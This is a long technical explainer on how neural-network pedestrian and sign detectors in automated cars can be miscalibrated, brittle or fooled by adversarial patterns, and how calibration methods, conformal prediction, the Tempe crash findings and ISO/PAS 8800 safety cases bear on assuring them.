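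Data uncertainty, such as that caused by blur, is a reason to slow down or rely on another sensor. Model uncertainty, such as that caused by an unfamiliar outfit, is a reason to do the same and for the developers to collect new data. Abrecht and colleagues note that a single network can estimate data uncertainty if it trains with a suitable loss, but that estimating model uncertainty requires an additional source of information. They also mention *ontological* uncertainty, which concerns things missing from the developers' description of the world, and think that neither the network nor the car may be able to quantify it.

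Developers can also estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task. If four networks each give a figure a score of 0.5, the matching scores suggest that the image is ambiguous, which is data uncertainty. If two give 0.95 and two give 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but the disagreement suggests model uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that requires less computation, runs one network several times with different neurons switched off at random.

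Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence of a correct result than disagreement is of an error. If all four networks rely on legs to recognise people, they will all miss a person whose legs are hidden behind a parked car.

### Rescaling the scores

The simplest remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number T before applying softmax. With T = 2, raw scores of 4 and 1 become 2 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.82. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled images kept out of training. With this method, Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of their 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

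Temperature scaling does not change the order of the classes, so the network makes the same mistakes with less confidence. It also would not have been enough to detect the man with the umbrella. His score of 0.41 corresponds to a raw score of −0.36. Dividing this by 2 raises the score to 0.45, but no temperature can raise it above 0.5 because the raw score stays negative. To detect him, developers would also have to lower the threshold.

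Temperature scaling also can't repair the flaw that Hein and colleagues found. Dividing a lead of 0.3α by T slows its growth, but the lead still grows without limit as α increases.

A more flexible method is isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the share of correct predictions observed around that score, adjusted so that a higher original score never gets a lower new one. It can correct a network that is overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) summarises work by Kuzucu and colleagues in which an object detector corrected this way after training had a calibration error more than 7 percentage points lower than that of a detector calibrated during training.

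Guo and colleagues assumed that the calibration and test images came from the same distribution. This assumption fails for cars whenever the weather changes.

### Detectors in bad weather and in another city

Recent measurements show how much the violation matters. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, studied a detector that locates objects in three dimensions from several cameras. They measured its calibration error on ordinary scenes, on scenes with artificial disturbances such as snow and changes in brightness, and in Singapore after training and calibrating a version only in Boston. The figures are percentages, and each correction treats every class of object separately:

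| Correction | Ordinary scenes | Disturbed scenes | Boston to Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 10.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3 | 10.3 | 8.5 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| Isotonic regression with a familiarity measure | 3.0 | 7.2 | 3.6 |

Recalibration still helps under changed conditions, but much less. After isotonic regression, the error in disturbed scenes is almost as high as the uncorrected error in ordinary scenes. The familiarity measure in the last row adjusts the score using an estimate of how closely the network's internal features for an object resemble those of correctly detected training objects. It made a clear difference in Singapore but very little in the disturbed scenes.

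In the same study, an ensemble of six networks did surprisingly badly, with a calibration error of 9.1% on ordinary scenes. That was slightly worse than one uncorrected network, and the ensemble was also less accurate. Beemelmanns and colleagues trace this to the step that combines the networks' boxes, which often merged neighbouring objects such as traffic cones. The result shows that a method that works for classifying whole images may not carry over to detecting many objects at once, though it doesn't refute ensembles in general.

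A detector can lose its calibration when the mix of driving conditions changes, even if its behaviour in each condition stays the same. Suppose it gives 1,000 boxes a score of 0.90. Of these, 900 come from daytime images and 95% are correct, while 100 come from night images and only 45% are correct. In total, 855 + 45 = 900 boxes are correct, so the score looks calibrated. If the car then drives more at night, so that half of the boxes with this score come from night images, only 70% will be correct. The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that confidence can become too high or too low in new conditions, by amounts that vary with object class and size. It adds that recalibration is difficult without labelled images from those conditions.

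One set of results seems to conflict with this. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and at night. The ECE of three YOLO detectors stayed below 0.03 in every condition, even though their accuracy fell by more than half at night. The ECE of DETR, which uses a transformer, rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night, and that of Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, rose from 0.20 to 0.28 in rain.

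This is less reassuring than it looks because ECE covers only the boxes that a detector produces. The most accurate YOLO model found 55% of the people in the clear scenes but only 36% at night, and the people it missed did not affect its ECE. *Correctness Metric Matters* lists ignoring missed objects and sensitivity to the score threshold among the flaws in how researchers usually measure calibration.

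A low score threshold can make the ECE very small by admitting many low-scoring boxes. Suppose a detector produces 9,900 boxes with a score of 0.01, of which 1% are correct, and 100 boxes with a score of 0.90, of which 60 are correct. The high-scoring boxes are badly overconfident, but they make up only 1% of the total, so the ECE is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. Without the low-scoring boxes, the ECE would be 0.30. Differences in the number of low-scoring boxes could therefore explain part of the gap between YOLO and the other detectors.

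### Recognising unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection leaves the score as it is and tries to identify inputs that are unlike the training data, so that the car can avoid relying on the network's output for them. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the simplest version, which treats an input as unfamiliar if the network's confidence is below a threshold.

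That works badly if the network is confident about everything. Hein and colleagues set the threshold for their ten-class network so that it accepted 95% of familiar photographs, but it also accepted 78% of the house numbers. They retrained the network with an extra penalty for being confident about noise images, including the worst noise image that a search could find near each one. The retrained network accepted only 12% of the house numbers and classified familiar photographs as accurately as before.

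The retraining hardly helped with images that looked more like the training data. The network accepted 72% of photographs of everyday things from other classes before the retraining and 71% after. A pedestrian in unusual clothes on an ordinary road is closer to this case, since most of the image resembles the training data.

SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images runs only after a detection, so it can prevent some ghost braking but cannot flag a missed person. Such a check also needs to be tested. Abrecht and colleagues point out that any uncertainty estimate from a DNN can fail on new data, just like the DNN's other outputs.

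### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction provides a mathematical guarantee, whereas the methods described so far only improve the scores. In its basic form, it replaces a single answer with a set of classes, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", that contains the correct class with a probability the developers choose.

For a guarantee of 90%, developers could take 99 labelled images that the network has not trained on. For each image, they calculate an error score, such as 1 minus the network's confidence in the correct class. They sort the 99 scores and use the 90th smallest as a cut-off. For a new image, they calculate the same score for every class, and the set includes each class that scores no higher than the cut-off.

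If the new image is of the same kind as the other 99, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct class. This proof applies to any network, calibrated or not, and does not require knowing how the network computes its scores.

The condition "of the same kind" is called exchangeability. It means that shuffling the new image in with the others would not change the probabilities. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) warns that driving can violate this condition when the weather, lighting or sensors change.

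A related method, conformal risk control, can limit the share of objects that a detector misses. Developers pick the highest score threshold τ that satisfies

(n/(n + 1)) × R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration images, R(τ) is the average share of objects missed in them, and α is the miss rate that the developers allow. With 99 images and α = 0.20, the detector may miss at most 19.2% of objects in the calibration images. The small margin allows for the limited sample.

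Taylor and colleagues applied this, with a limit of 20%, to a YOLO detector trained on general photographs. When they set the threshold using images from clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. The guarantee did not apply at night because night images are not exchangeable with daytime ones.

Setting a separate threshold for each combination of weather and time of day restored the limit, but at night it produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, too many for any emergency braking system to act on. The system must also identify the current condition, and the camera-based methods tested could not reliably identify fog. Stricter limits were often impossible to meet at any threshold because the detector produced no matching box for 11% to 18% of objects. Meeting SMIRK's limit of 7% would therefore require a better detector.

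Even where the guarantee holds, it applies only on average. If wheelchair users made up 1% of pedestrians, a detector that missed all of them and 19% of other pedestrians would have an overall miss rate of 19.8%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports the same weakness in practice. The guarantee held on test images similar to the calibration images, but not for each class separately, so it failed when the mix of classes changed.

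### Is non-interpretability to blame?

Readable models can also give unreliable confidence scores, so opacity is not the cause. If only three training examples reach a leaf of a decision tree and all three are pedestrians, the tree may give the next object that reaches it a 100% probability of being a pedestrian. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) traces isotonic recalibration to a 2002 paper by Zadrozny and Elkan, who used it to correct the confidence scores of simpler models, including decision trees.

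The theorem about ReLU networks also applies to a linear softmax model with two inputs, even though such a model is very easy to interpret. Its raw scores follow the same linear formula for all inputs, so its confidence approaches 1 as the input moves away from the origin in almost any direction.

Developers can recalibrate a network without understanding it. Temperature scaling uses only the raw scores, and conformal prediction works for any function. The familiarity measure of Beemelmanns and colleagues uses the network's internal features, but developers don't need to know what those features represent.

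A perception network's opacity makes its confidence scores hard to check. In the decision tree, an engineer can see that the 100% rests on three examples and decide not to trust it. But she cannot trace a network's score of 0.95 for a box to the evidence behind it. She can only collect many boxes with similar scores and count how many are correct, and the result applies only to boxes from the same kind of images.

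Checking high confidence scores takes a lot of data. By the 3/n bound, an engineer would need about 3,000 independent boxes without an error to support the claim that boxes scoring 0.999 are correct at least 99.9% of the time. She would need another 3,000 for night driving, and more for rain at night. She can't check the scores this way for a situation that nobody has thought of, because she has no boxes to count.

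The count also doesn't show whether an individual score of 0.95 is well founded. One box may score 0.95 because the network responded to a pedestrian's head and legs, and another because it responded to the stripes of a zebra crossing. Both can belong to a group in which 95% of boxes are correct, but only the first score is likely to stay high once the pedestrian has left the crossing. Willers and colleagues suggest that grey-box methods could help, for example by comparing the parts of an image that decided a detection with those that usually decide detections of that class. A mismatch would give engineers a reason to doubt an individual score, provided that the method identifies those parts correctly.

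## Brittleness under small changes to the image

A perception network may give a pedestrian a score of 0.95 in one image and 0.40 in an almost identical one. Abrecht and colleagues call a network brittle if a change to the input that preserves the scene's meaning can greatly change the output.

Brittleness differs from other failures because it is defined by comparing two images. A brittle network detects a woman on a crossing but misses her when the image is slightly darker or shifted by a pixel. A network that misses a man in dark clothes in the original image and in every slightly altered version makes an ordinary error. One that mistakes an electric scooter rider for a pedestrian fails on a new kind of object.

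Any component that makes a yes-or-no decision has a boundary where a tiny change flips the answer. SMIRK's program raises an alert at 3.99 seconds but not at 4.01, which is acceptable because both situations are borderline. In a brittle network, the boundary also runs close to images that people find clear.

A brittle network violates the kind of invariant that Salay and Czarnecki suggest, so engineers can test for brittleness without defining "pedestrian".

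### Noise, rain and glare

Tests of natural corruption usually start from labelled photographs. A program adds noise, blur or snow at several strengths, and researchers measure the network's accuracy at each. The original labels still apply because the objects do not move. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) introduced such a benchmark for object detectors, motivated by winter driving, and released software that can corrupt any set of images.

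Newer detectors are still brittle. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR on corrupted versions of a standard set of everyday photographs. All four lost accuracy steadily as the corruption grew. Corruptions designed to disrupt the structure of objects generally reduced accuracy more than plausible variations in picture quality did.

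A steady decline in the average can hide abrupt changes in single detections. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 pedestrians in clean images, 84 with light noise and 75 with heavier noise. The detection rate falls gradually, but each of the 15 lost pedestrians went from detected to missed at some noise level. Comparisons between types of degradation can also mislead. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) plots each type on its own scale, so the third level of blur is not necessarily as severe as the third level of noise.

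Losses can be very large, as they were on the pixelated photographs D'Amour and colleagues used. The losses Mahin and colleagues measured at night are weaker evidence of brittleness, because the night images show different scenes from the daytime ones and may include people no human viewer could see.

Artificially corrupting images isolates the cause of a detection failure better than testing in real weather, but it is less realistic. Besides degrading the image, real rain wets the road, adds reflections and brings out umbrellas. According to Mahin and colleagues, controlled comparisons across real weather conditions have not yet been explored enough for current driving detectors.

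### A shift of one pixel

A small shift or change of scale in an image can drastically alter an image network's prediction. Most layers apply the same weights at every position, so a small shift should hardly matter. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) examines why it often does.

One reason is that networks shrink the image as it passes through the layers, typically by keeping only some positions. Suppose a layer's responses along one row are

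0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0

and the next layer keeps the first, third and fifth. It receives 0, 9, 0. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the 9 moves to the fourth position and the next layer receives 0, 0, 0. The strong response has vanished, although the scene is the same.

Engineers who design audio and video equipment avoid this by smoothing a signal before they discard samples, which keeps its detail within the limit set by the sampling theorem. Averaging each value with its two neighbours would turn the 9 into three 3s, at least one of which would remain in either position. Azulay and Weiss found that the usual network designs do not follow the theorem. However, smoothing also removes fine detail that might help to detect a distant pedestrian.

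A car's camera produces such shifts all the time, because the car moves and vibrates between images.

### How imperceptible changes add up

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered, as little as possible, so that a network gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a network's classification of a photograph by shifting its pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

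Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes to an image can mislead deep networks because the networks behave in a largely linear way. Researchers had previously suspected that the networks' extreme non-linearity was responsible. Goodfellow and colleagues began with a plain linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs.

Let w₁ to wₙ be the weights, and let each input change by at most ε. In the worst case, every input moves in the direction that lowers the score, so that all the small effects add up:

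largest shift = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n

where m is the average absolute weight. With 100,000 inputs, m = 0.001 and ε = 1/255, the shift is

(1/255) × 0.001 × 100,000 ≈ 0.39

Suppose a box around a pedestrian has a raw score of 0.2, which the sigmoid function converts to a confidence of 0.55. Changing each value in the image by at most one level out of 255 can lower the raw score by 0.39, which reduces the confidence to 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector no longer reports the pedestrian.

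With a million inputs and the same average weight, the shift would be 3.9, enough to lower a confidence of 0.95 to 0.28. If the weights shrank in inverse proportion to the number of inputs, the shift would stay at 0.39.

Random noise is far less harmful because its effects mostly cancel. If all 100,000 weights have size 0.001 and each input rises or falls by ε at random, the typical shift is ε × 0.001 × √100,000, or about 0.0012, which is over 300 times smaller than the worst case. A network can therefore pass a test with camera noise and still fail on a different change of the same size to the same image.

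Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on logistic regression, a linear model followed by a sigmoid. The model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When every pixel could change by a quarter of the range from black to white, this rose to 99%. The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits easily.

### How well the linear argument fits deep networks

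A deep ReLU network follows a single linear formula only within each region of its input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and that the path between them crossed more region boundaries than a path in a random direction. This contradicts a literal reading of the linear explanation, which attributes adversarial examples to the network's linear behavior and would place both images in the same region.

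For deep networks, this contradicts the simple form of the explanation. It does not affect the arithmetic for linear models, and a function made of many linear pieces can still change greatly over a short distance.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved that, on a simple synthetic dataset with many dimensions, a model's error rate limits how far an average input can be from the nearest misclassified one. This limit applies to any type of model.

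A sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions shows why. The first coordinate of a random point on it roughly follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Suppose a model is wrong only on the 1% of points whose first coordinate is above 2.33/√n. Half of all points have a first coordinate above zero, so they lie within about 2.33/√n of an error. That distance is 0.23 for n = 100 and 0.0023 for n = 1,000,000. No other arrangement of the same share of errors would keep them farther from the other points than this single cap does.

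On such a dataset, a developer could remove the brittleness only by greatly reducing the network's ordinary errors. The calculation shows that having many dimensions can make a network brittle, but it does not predict how brittle a given pedestrian detector is, because street scenes are not spread evenly over a sphere.

### Patterns that people do not see

These arguments explain how small changes can have large effects, but not why training would produce such sensitive weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that sensitive patterns are useful for predicting the label. Training rewards accuracy, so a network will use any such pattern, whether or not people can see it.

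Let the label y be +1 for a pedestrian and −1 otherwise, and let f(x) measure how strongly a pattern appears in image x. Ilyas and colleagues call the pattern useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, and robust if the average stays above zero after the worst allowed change to each image. A leg shape might average 0.6 normally and 0.5 after the worst change, while a faint texture might average 0.8 normally but −0.3 afterward. Ordinary training doesn't favor the leg shape because it optimizes only for performance on images without these changes.

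"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) describes an experiment with photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. Each photograph was altered very slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, and was then given that class as its label. For example, a picture of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat". To people, the whole set looked mislabelled. A new network trained on these pictures nevertheless classified unaltered photographs with good accuracy, so the invisible alterations must have carried real information about the new classes.

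In a second experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the patterns that a robust network used. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images was both accurate and fairly robust. Another network, trained on images rebuilt from an ordinary network's patterns, was accurate but had almost no robustness.

The account also explains why one adversarial example often fools several networks, since networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues allow that adversarial examples can have other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that exploit such patterns from "adversarial bugs", which look like blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are, arguing that a network should be able to learn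 good representations from really useful patterns alone.

### Printed patches and production cars

An attacker cannot normally edit the pixels in a car's camera images. Printed patterns are the more practical threat because, as Willers and colleagues point out, they change the car's surroundings and do not require hacking the vehicle.

Tests on research models make this threat look serious. *DARTS* (2018) reported drive-by tests in which the best altered signs, designed using one classifier, fooled a second one more than 90% of the time. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), patches made to fool one of four sign classifiers fooled others in up to 74% of cases, though they seldom worked on one classifier with a different design.

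Production cars are harder to fool. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports an initial expectation that fewer than 5% of its signs would work on a commercial system. In a much broader test, Wang, Xie and colleagues drove four recent car models from popular brands towards stop signs and 25 mph signs carrying patches from three published methods (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024). Of 30 combinations of car, sign, method and research model, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. The other two worked every time, both on the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the methods.

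Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is an important reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If it works 90% of the time at each of 20 independent moments, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is

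0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

The same memory makes a false sign easier to plant. A fake with only a 10% chance of being accepted as real at each moment has an 88% chance of being accepted at least once, and the car then stores it.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every patch and the car fooled by two of the patches had it. The manufacturers' networks may differ more from the research models than those models differ from one another. The tests also took place at 5 mph on a sunny car park roof. They used patches designed for other networks, so they do not show how the cars would respond to a patch designed for their own.

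The rest of the driving system can also compensate for a detection error. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a detector miss over 70% of its targets but had no effect on the complete system, including tracking, planning and control. But it also cites patches on the road surface that made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react. Comparable tests with pedestrians are mostly done in simulators. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) used simulated pedestrians in patterned T-shirts because a road test would be costly and could endanger people.

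*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* analyses lack of robustness as both a safety hazard and a security threat, because the weakness that attackers exploit can also contribute to accidental failures.

### Flicker between images, and the Tempe crash

Brittleness can also appear over time. Abrecht and colleagues describe objects that a network detects only now and then in a short video, or with widely varying confidence, although little changes from one image to the next. If the detection threshold is 0.5 and a network gives a pedestrian scores of 0.52, 0.48, 0.53 and 0.47 in four consecutive images, it detects the pedestrian in the first and third images and misses them in the other two. The tracker then has to treat the detections as either one person or several false alarms.

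A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what unstable labels can do to the rest of a system. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the system's output second by second in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

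| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
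| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car detected her early enough to stop. But whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions. It couldn't calculate her speed from a single position, so it repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object. It never predicted that she would walk into the car's lane.

It is unclear how much of this a neural network caused. The first label came from the radar and the later ones from the lidar, not from a camera. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the system combined its sensors, but neither report identifies the type of model that assigned the labels. The input also changed a lot over five seconds as the woman crossed and the car approached, so not every new label is evidence of brittleness. The NTSB links the failure to recognise her as a pedestrian partly to the design, which made no allowance for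 people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The unstable labels led to a collision because of other design decisions. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Its designers had also ruled out emergency braking that would reduce the severity of a crash but not prevent it. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It attributed several contributing factors to Uber's poor safety culture.

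Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. In the company's simulation of the crash, a newer version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. That version included several changes, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of keeping the history.

### What the remedies cost

**Adversarial training** includes altered images in the training process. Instead of the ordinary loss, developers minimise the average of

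max L(x + δ, y)

where L is the loss, y the correct label, and the maximum covers every allowed change δ to the image x. Finding a bad δ takes extra computation for every training image. If the search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits, using a quick method to generate altered digits for the training. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and accuracy on ordinary digits improved slightly. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two variants. The 17.9% is probably optimistic, because they tested the network with the same quick method used in training.

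Adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy on harder tasks, and Abrecht and colleagues warn that it may also weaken a network against some natural corruptions. Networks trained so that their local robustness can be proved also lose accuracy. Suppose adversarial training raises the share of pedestrians missed in normal traffic from 2% to 3%, and one encounter in 10,000 involves an attack. Over 10,000 encounters, the car would miss about 100 more people to prevent at most one miss caused by an attack. Adversarial training also covers only the changes that developers planned for. A network that withstands tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when a patch completely changes a few pixels.

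**Augmentation** means training a network on extra copies of its images that developers have shifted, rotated, darkened or blurred. Houben and colleagues describe random erasing, which blanks out parts of an image so that the network learns to recognise partly hidden objects. Azulay and Weiss found that networks learn to ignore such changes only for images very similar to typical training images. A network might therefore still detect an adult on a pavement after a one-pixel shift, but miss someone lying in the road after the same shift.

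**Sensor fusion** leaves the network unchanged and adds a second sensor to detect what the first one misses. Its benefit depends on how the system combines their detections. Suppose a camera misses 2% of pedestrians and causes one false alarm per 1,000 kilometres, while a radar independently misses 5% and causes three. If the car brakes when either sensor detects someone, it misses only 0.1% of pedestrians but brakes needlessly up to four times per 1,000 kilometres. If it brakes only when both agree, false alarms become rare, but it misses 6.9% of pedestrians. SMIRK uses the second rule, with the camera network confirming what the radar detects, so its radar offers no protection against a brittle camera network.

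The car in Tempe had cameras, radar and lidar, but its label for the woman kept changing. Memory helped three of the production cars keep track of traffic signs, but it is less useful for pedestrians because a pedestrian, unlike a sign, can walk two metres in a second and a half.

### A readable model can be just as brittle

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a logistic regression model that distinguished images of 3s from images of 7s. It had one weight for each of 784 pixels, so they could print the weights as a picture, and nothing about the model was hidden. Its error rate still rose from 1.6% to 99% when they added the most damaging pattern to the images. They noted that this pattern did not look related to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

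A linear model's transparency makes its brittleness easy to measure. An engineer can add up the absolute values of the weights and multiply by ε to find exactly how far the score can move. For a deep network, she has to either search for harmful changes, which may miss the worst one, or use a prover, which may run out of time. Opacity makes brittleness harder to measure, but it isn't required for brittleness, since transparent linear models are brittle too.

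Some evidence even points the other way, since the most robust of three models in the same study was also one of the hardest to interpret. A simple linear classifier of all ten digits got 99.9% of altered images wrong, compared with 89.4% for a deep network and 17.9% for the same kind of network after adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can at least represent a function that stays constant around each training image.

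Other causes of brittleness also do not depend on how readable a network is. A network's published design shows the step that discards positions when an image shrinks. The limit that Gilmer and colleagues proved applies to any model with the same error rate, readable or not.

Ilyas and colleagues give the best argument that brittleness and opacity are connected. If a network relies on patterns that people cannot see, those patterns make it both brittle and hard to understand, so a remedy for one problem could help with the other. Consistent with this, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training made their network's weights more localised and easier to interpret. An explanation that shows only features people recognise, such as legs and heads, may leave out some of the patterns an ordinary network uses, and so make it look more robust than it is.

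Opacity matters most when engineers try to repair a brittle network. If the network stops detecting a woman on a crossing after the image shifts by one pixel, they cannot tell which other pedestrians it might miss in the same way unless they know which pattern the shift disturbed.

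## How safety cases and ISO/PAS 8800 deal with an opaque component

Manufacturers have to decide whether a car is safe enough to sell, even though nobody can read its perception network, test it on every image or prove that it detects pedestrians. For conventional software, developers can support that decision largely by showing that they applied the methods ISO 26262 recommends. Salay and Czarnecki's scores suggest that most of the verification methods do not work on an unreadable component, so this evidence is much weaker for a network.

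In a safety case, developers state what has to be true for the car to be acceptably safe, choose evidence for it and explain why that evidence is enough. ISO 26262 already requires a safety case, but the emphasis changes for a neural network. The case for SMIRK's time-to-collision program could rely mainly on a code inspection and full branch coverage, whereas for the perception network, developers have to argue directly that it detects enough pedestrians.

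*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes two common ways to set out such an argument. In Claims-Argument-Evidence, developers break a large claim into smaller ones until they have evidence for each. In Goal Structuring Notation, they draw the goals, the strategies for reaching them and the evidence as a diagram.

### A short case for SMIRK

Borg and colleagues built SMIRK's case with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. It has six stages, from defining the scope of the case to integrating the network into the car, and produces 34 items such as requirements, data sets and test logs. The case covers the pedestrian detector, the check for unfamiliar images and the hand-written rules as one component. Its main claim is that this component is safe enough within SMIRK's ODD. A version condensed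 to four sub-claims looks like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Data:** the images cover the ODD | 4,928 simulated scenarios with different walking speeds, directions and distances; a formal review of the data specification | The simulator offered only eight human figures |
| **Performance:** the component misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres | 3.2% missed in images kept out of training | The average hides a 22% miss rate for partly hidden pedestrians |
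| **Robustness:** it detects upright pedestrians of any size and appearance | Separate results for men, women and children, and for walking and running | Three figures stand in for every possible appearance |
| **Monitoring:** it rejects objects unlike the training data | It rejected every cube and pyramid within 80 metres | It also rejected some pedestrians |

The network's opacity weakens the robustness claim most. The developers trained the network on three adults in casual or business clothes and verified it on a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. It coped well with the new figures. Even with the check for unfamiliar images switched on, the component missed the child in only 0.6% of images within 80 metres. But the claim covers every appearance, and three figures are a small sample. If engineers could see that the network ignored clothing, they would have a reason to extend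 the result to other people, but as it is they can only add more figures.

The check for unfamiliar images uses an autoencoder to rebuild the image inside each detected box. If the result differs too much from the original, the check rejects the detection. SMIRK needed this check because the detector alone produced 0.21 false detections per 100 images, above the limit of 0.1. The check reduced false detections to 0.015 per 100 images but raised the miss rate within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%.

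That is still below 7%, so the performance claim holds. However, according to the published counts, the check wrongly rejected 2,762 detections of pedestrians, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. The complete component missed him in 3.8% of his images, about thirty times the rate for the businesswoman. His work clothes are a likely reason, since nobody in the training data wore any, but this is hard to confirm from the autoencoder's weights, which are no easier to interpret than the detector's. A check that rejects unfamiliar images puts people at risk if they look different from those in the training data.

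Borg and colleagues also tested the whole system in 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, chosen to cover every pair of values for factors such as distance and speed. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time and avoided a collision in 23 of the drives. In the other two, the pedestrian started no more than 20 metres ahead. SMIRK never braked for a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid, but these results are weak evidence about ghost braking on real roads, because almost nothing in the simulated background changes except the clouds.

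### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

When Borg and colleagues wrote their safety case, ISO had no published document on the safety of AI in cars. In 2024 it issued ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a type of document that ISO can publish sooner than a full standard.

ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends clauses of ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of an AI system. For functional insufficiencies, it extends ISO 21448 with a model of their causes, which developers use to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. It also covers assurance arguments, data sets, testing and monitoring after release. ISO notes that the document focuses on machine learning in general and does not detail specific methods such as DNNs.

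*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to an AI model that estimates a battery's charge. It places the trained model and the AI system around it under ISO/PAS 8800, but keeps a conventional pre-processing program under ISO 26262, even if the program is part of the AI system. In a car like SMIRK's, engineers would therefore assess the image-resizing code under ISO 26262 and the pedestrian detector under ISO/PAS 8800.

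Two annexes of ISO/PAS 8800 address the difficulties with Part 6 of ISO 26262. Annex C is a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning. Annex F covers how to identify software units in systems based on neural networks, which engineers must do before they can apply the unit-level methods. Both annexes are informative, meaning they offer guidance but set no requirements. Engineers can test a group of layers separately by treating it as a unit, but doing so does not explain what its weights do.

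ISO acknowledges that it cannot give detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk, because AI has so many uses and the technology changes so quickly. It does not give the opacity of networks as a reason. ISO/PAS 8800 instead sets out principles for a safety argument specific to each project. This is more honest than listing methods that do not fit, but it gives assessors less to compare a case against. Two manufacturers could present quite different evidence for similar networks, and an assessor would have to judge whether each was enough.

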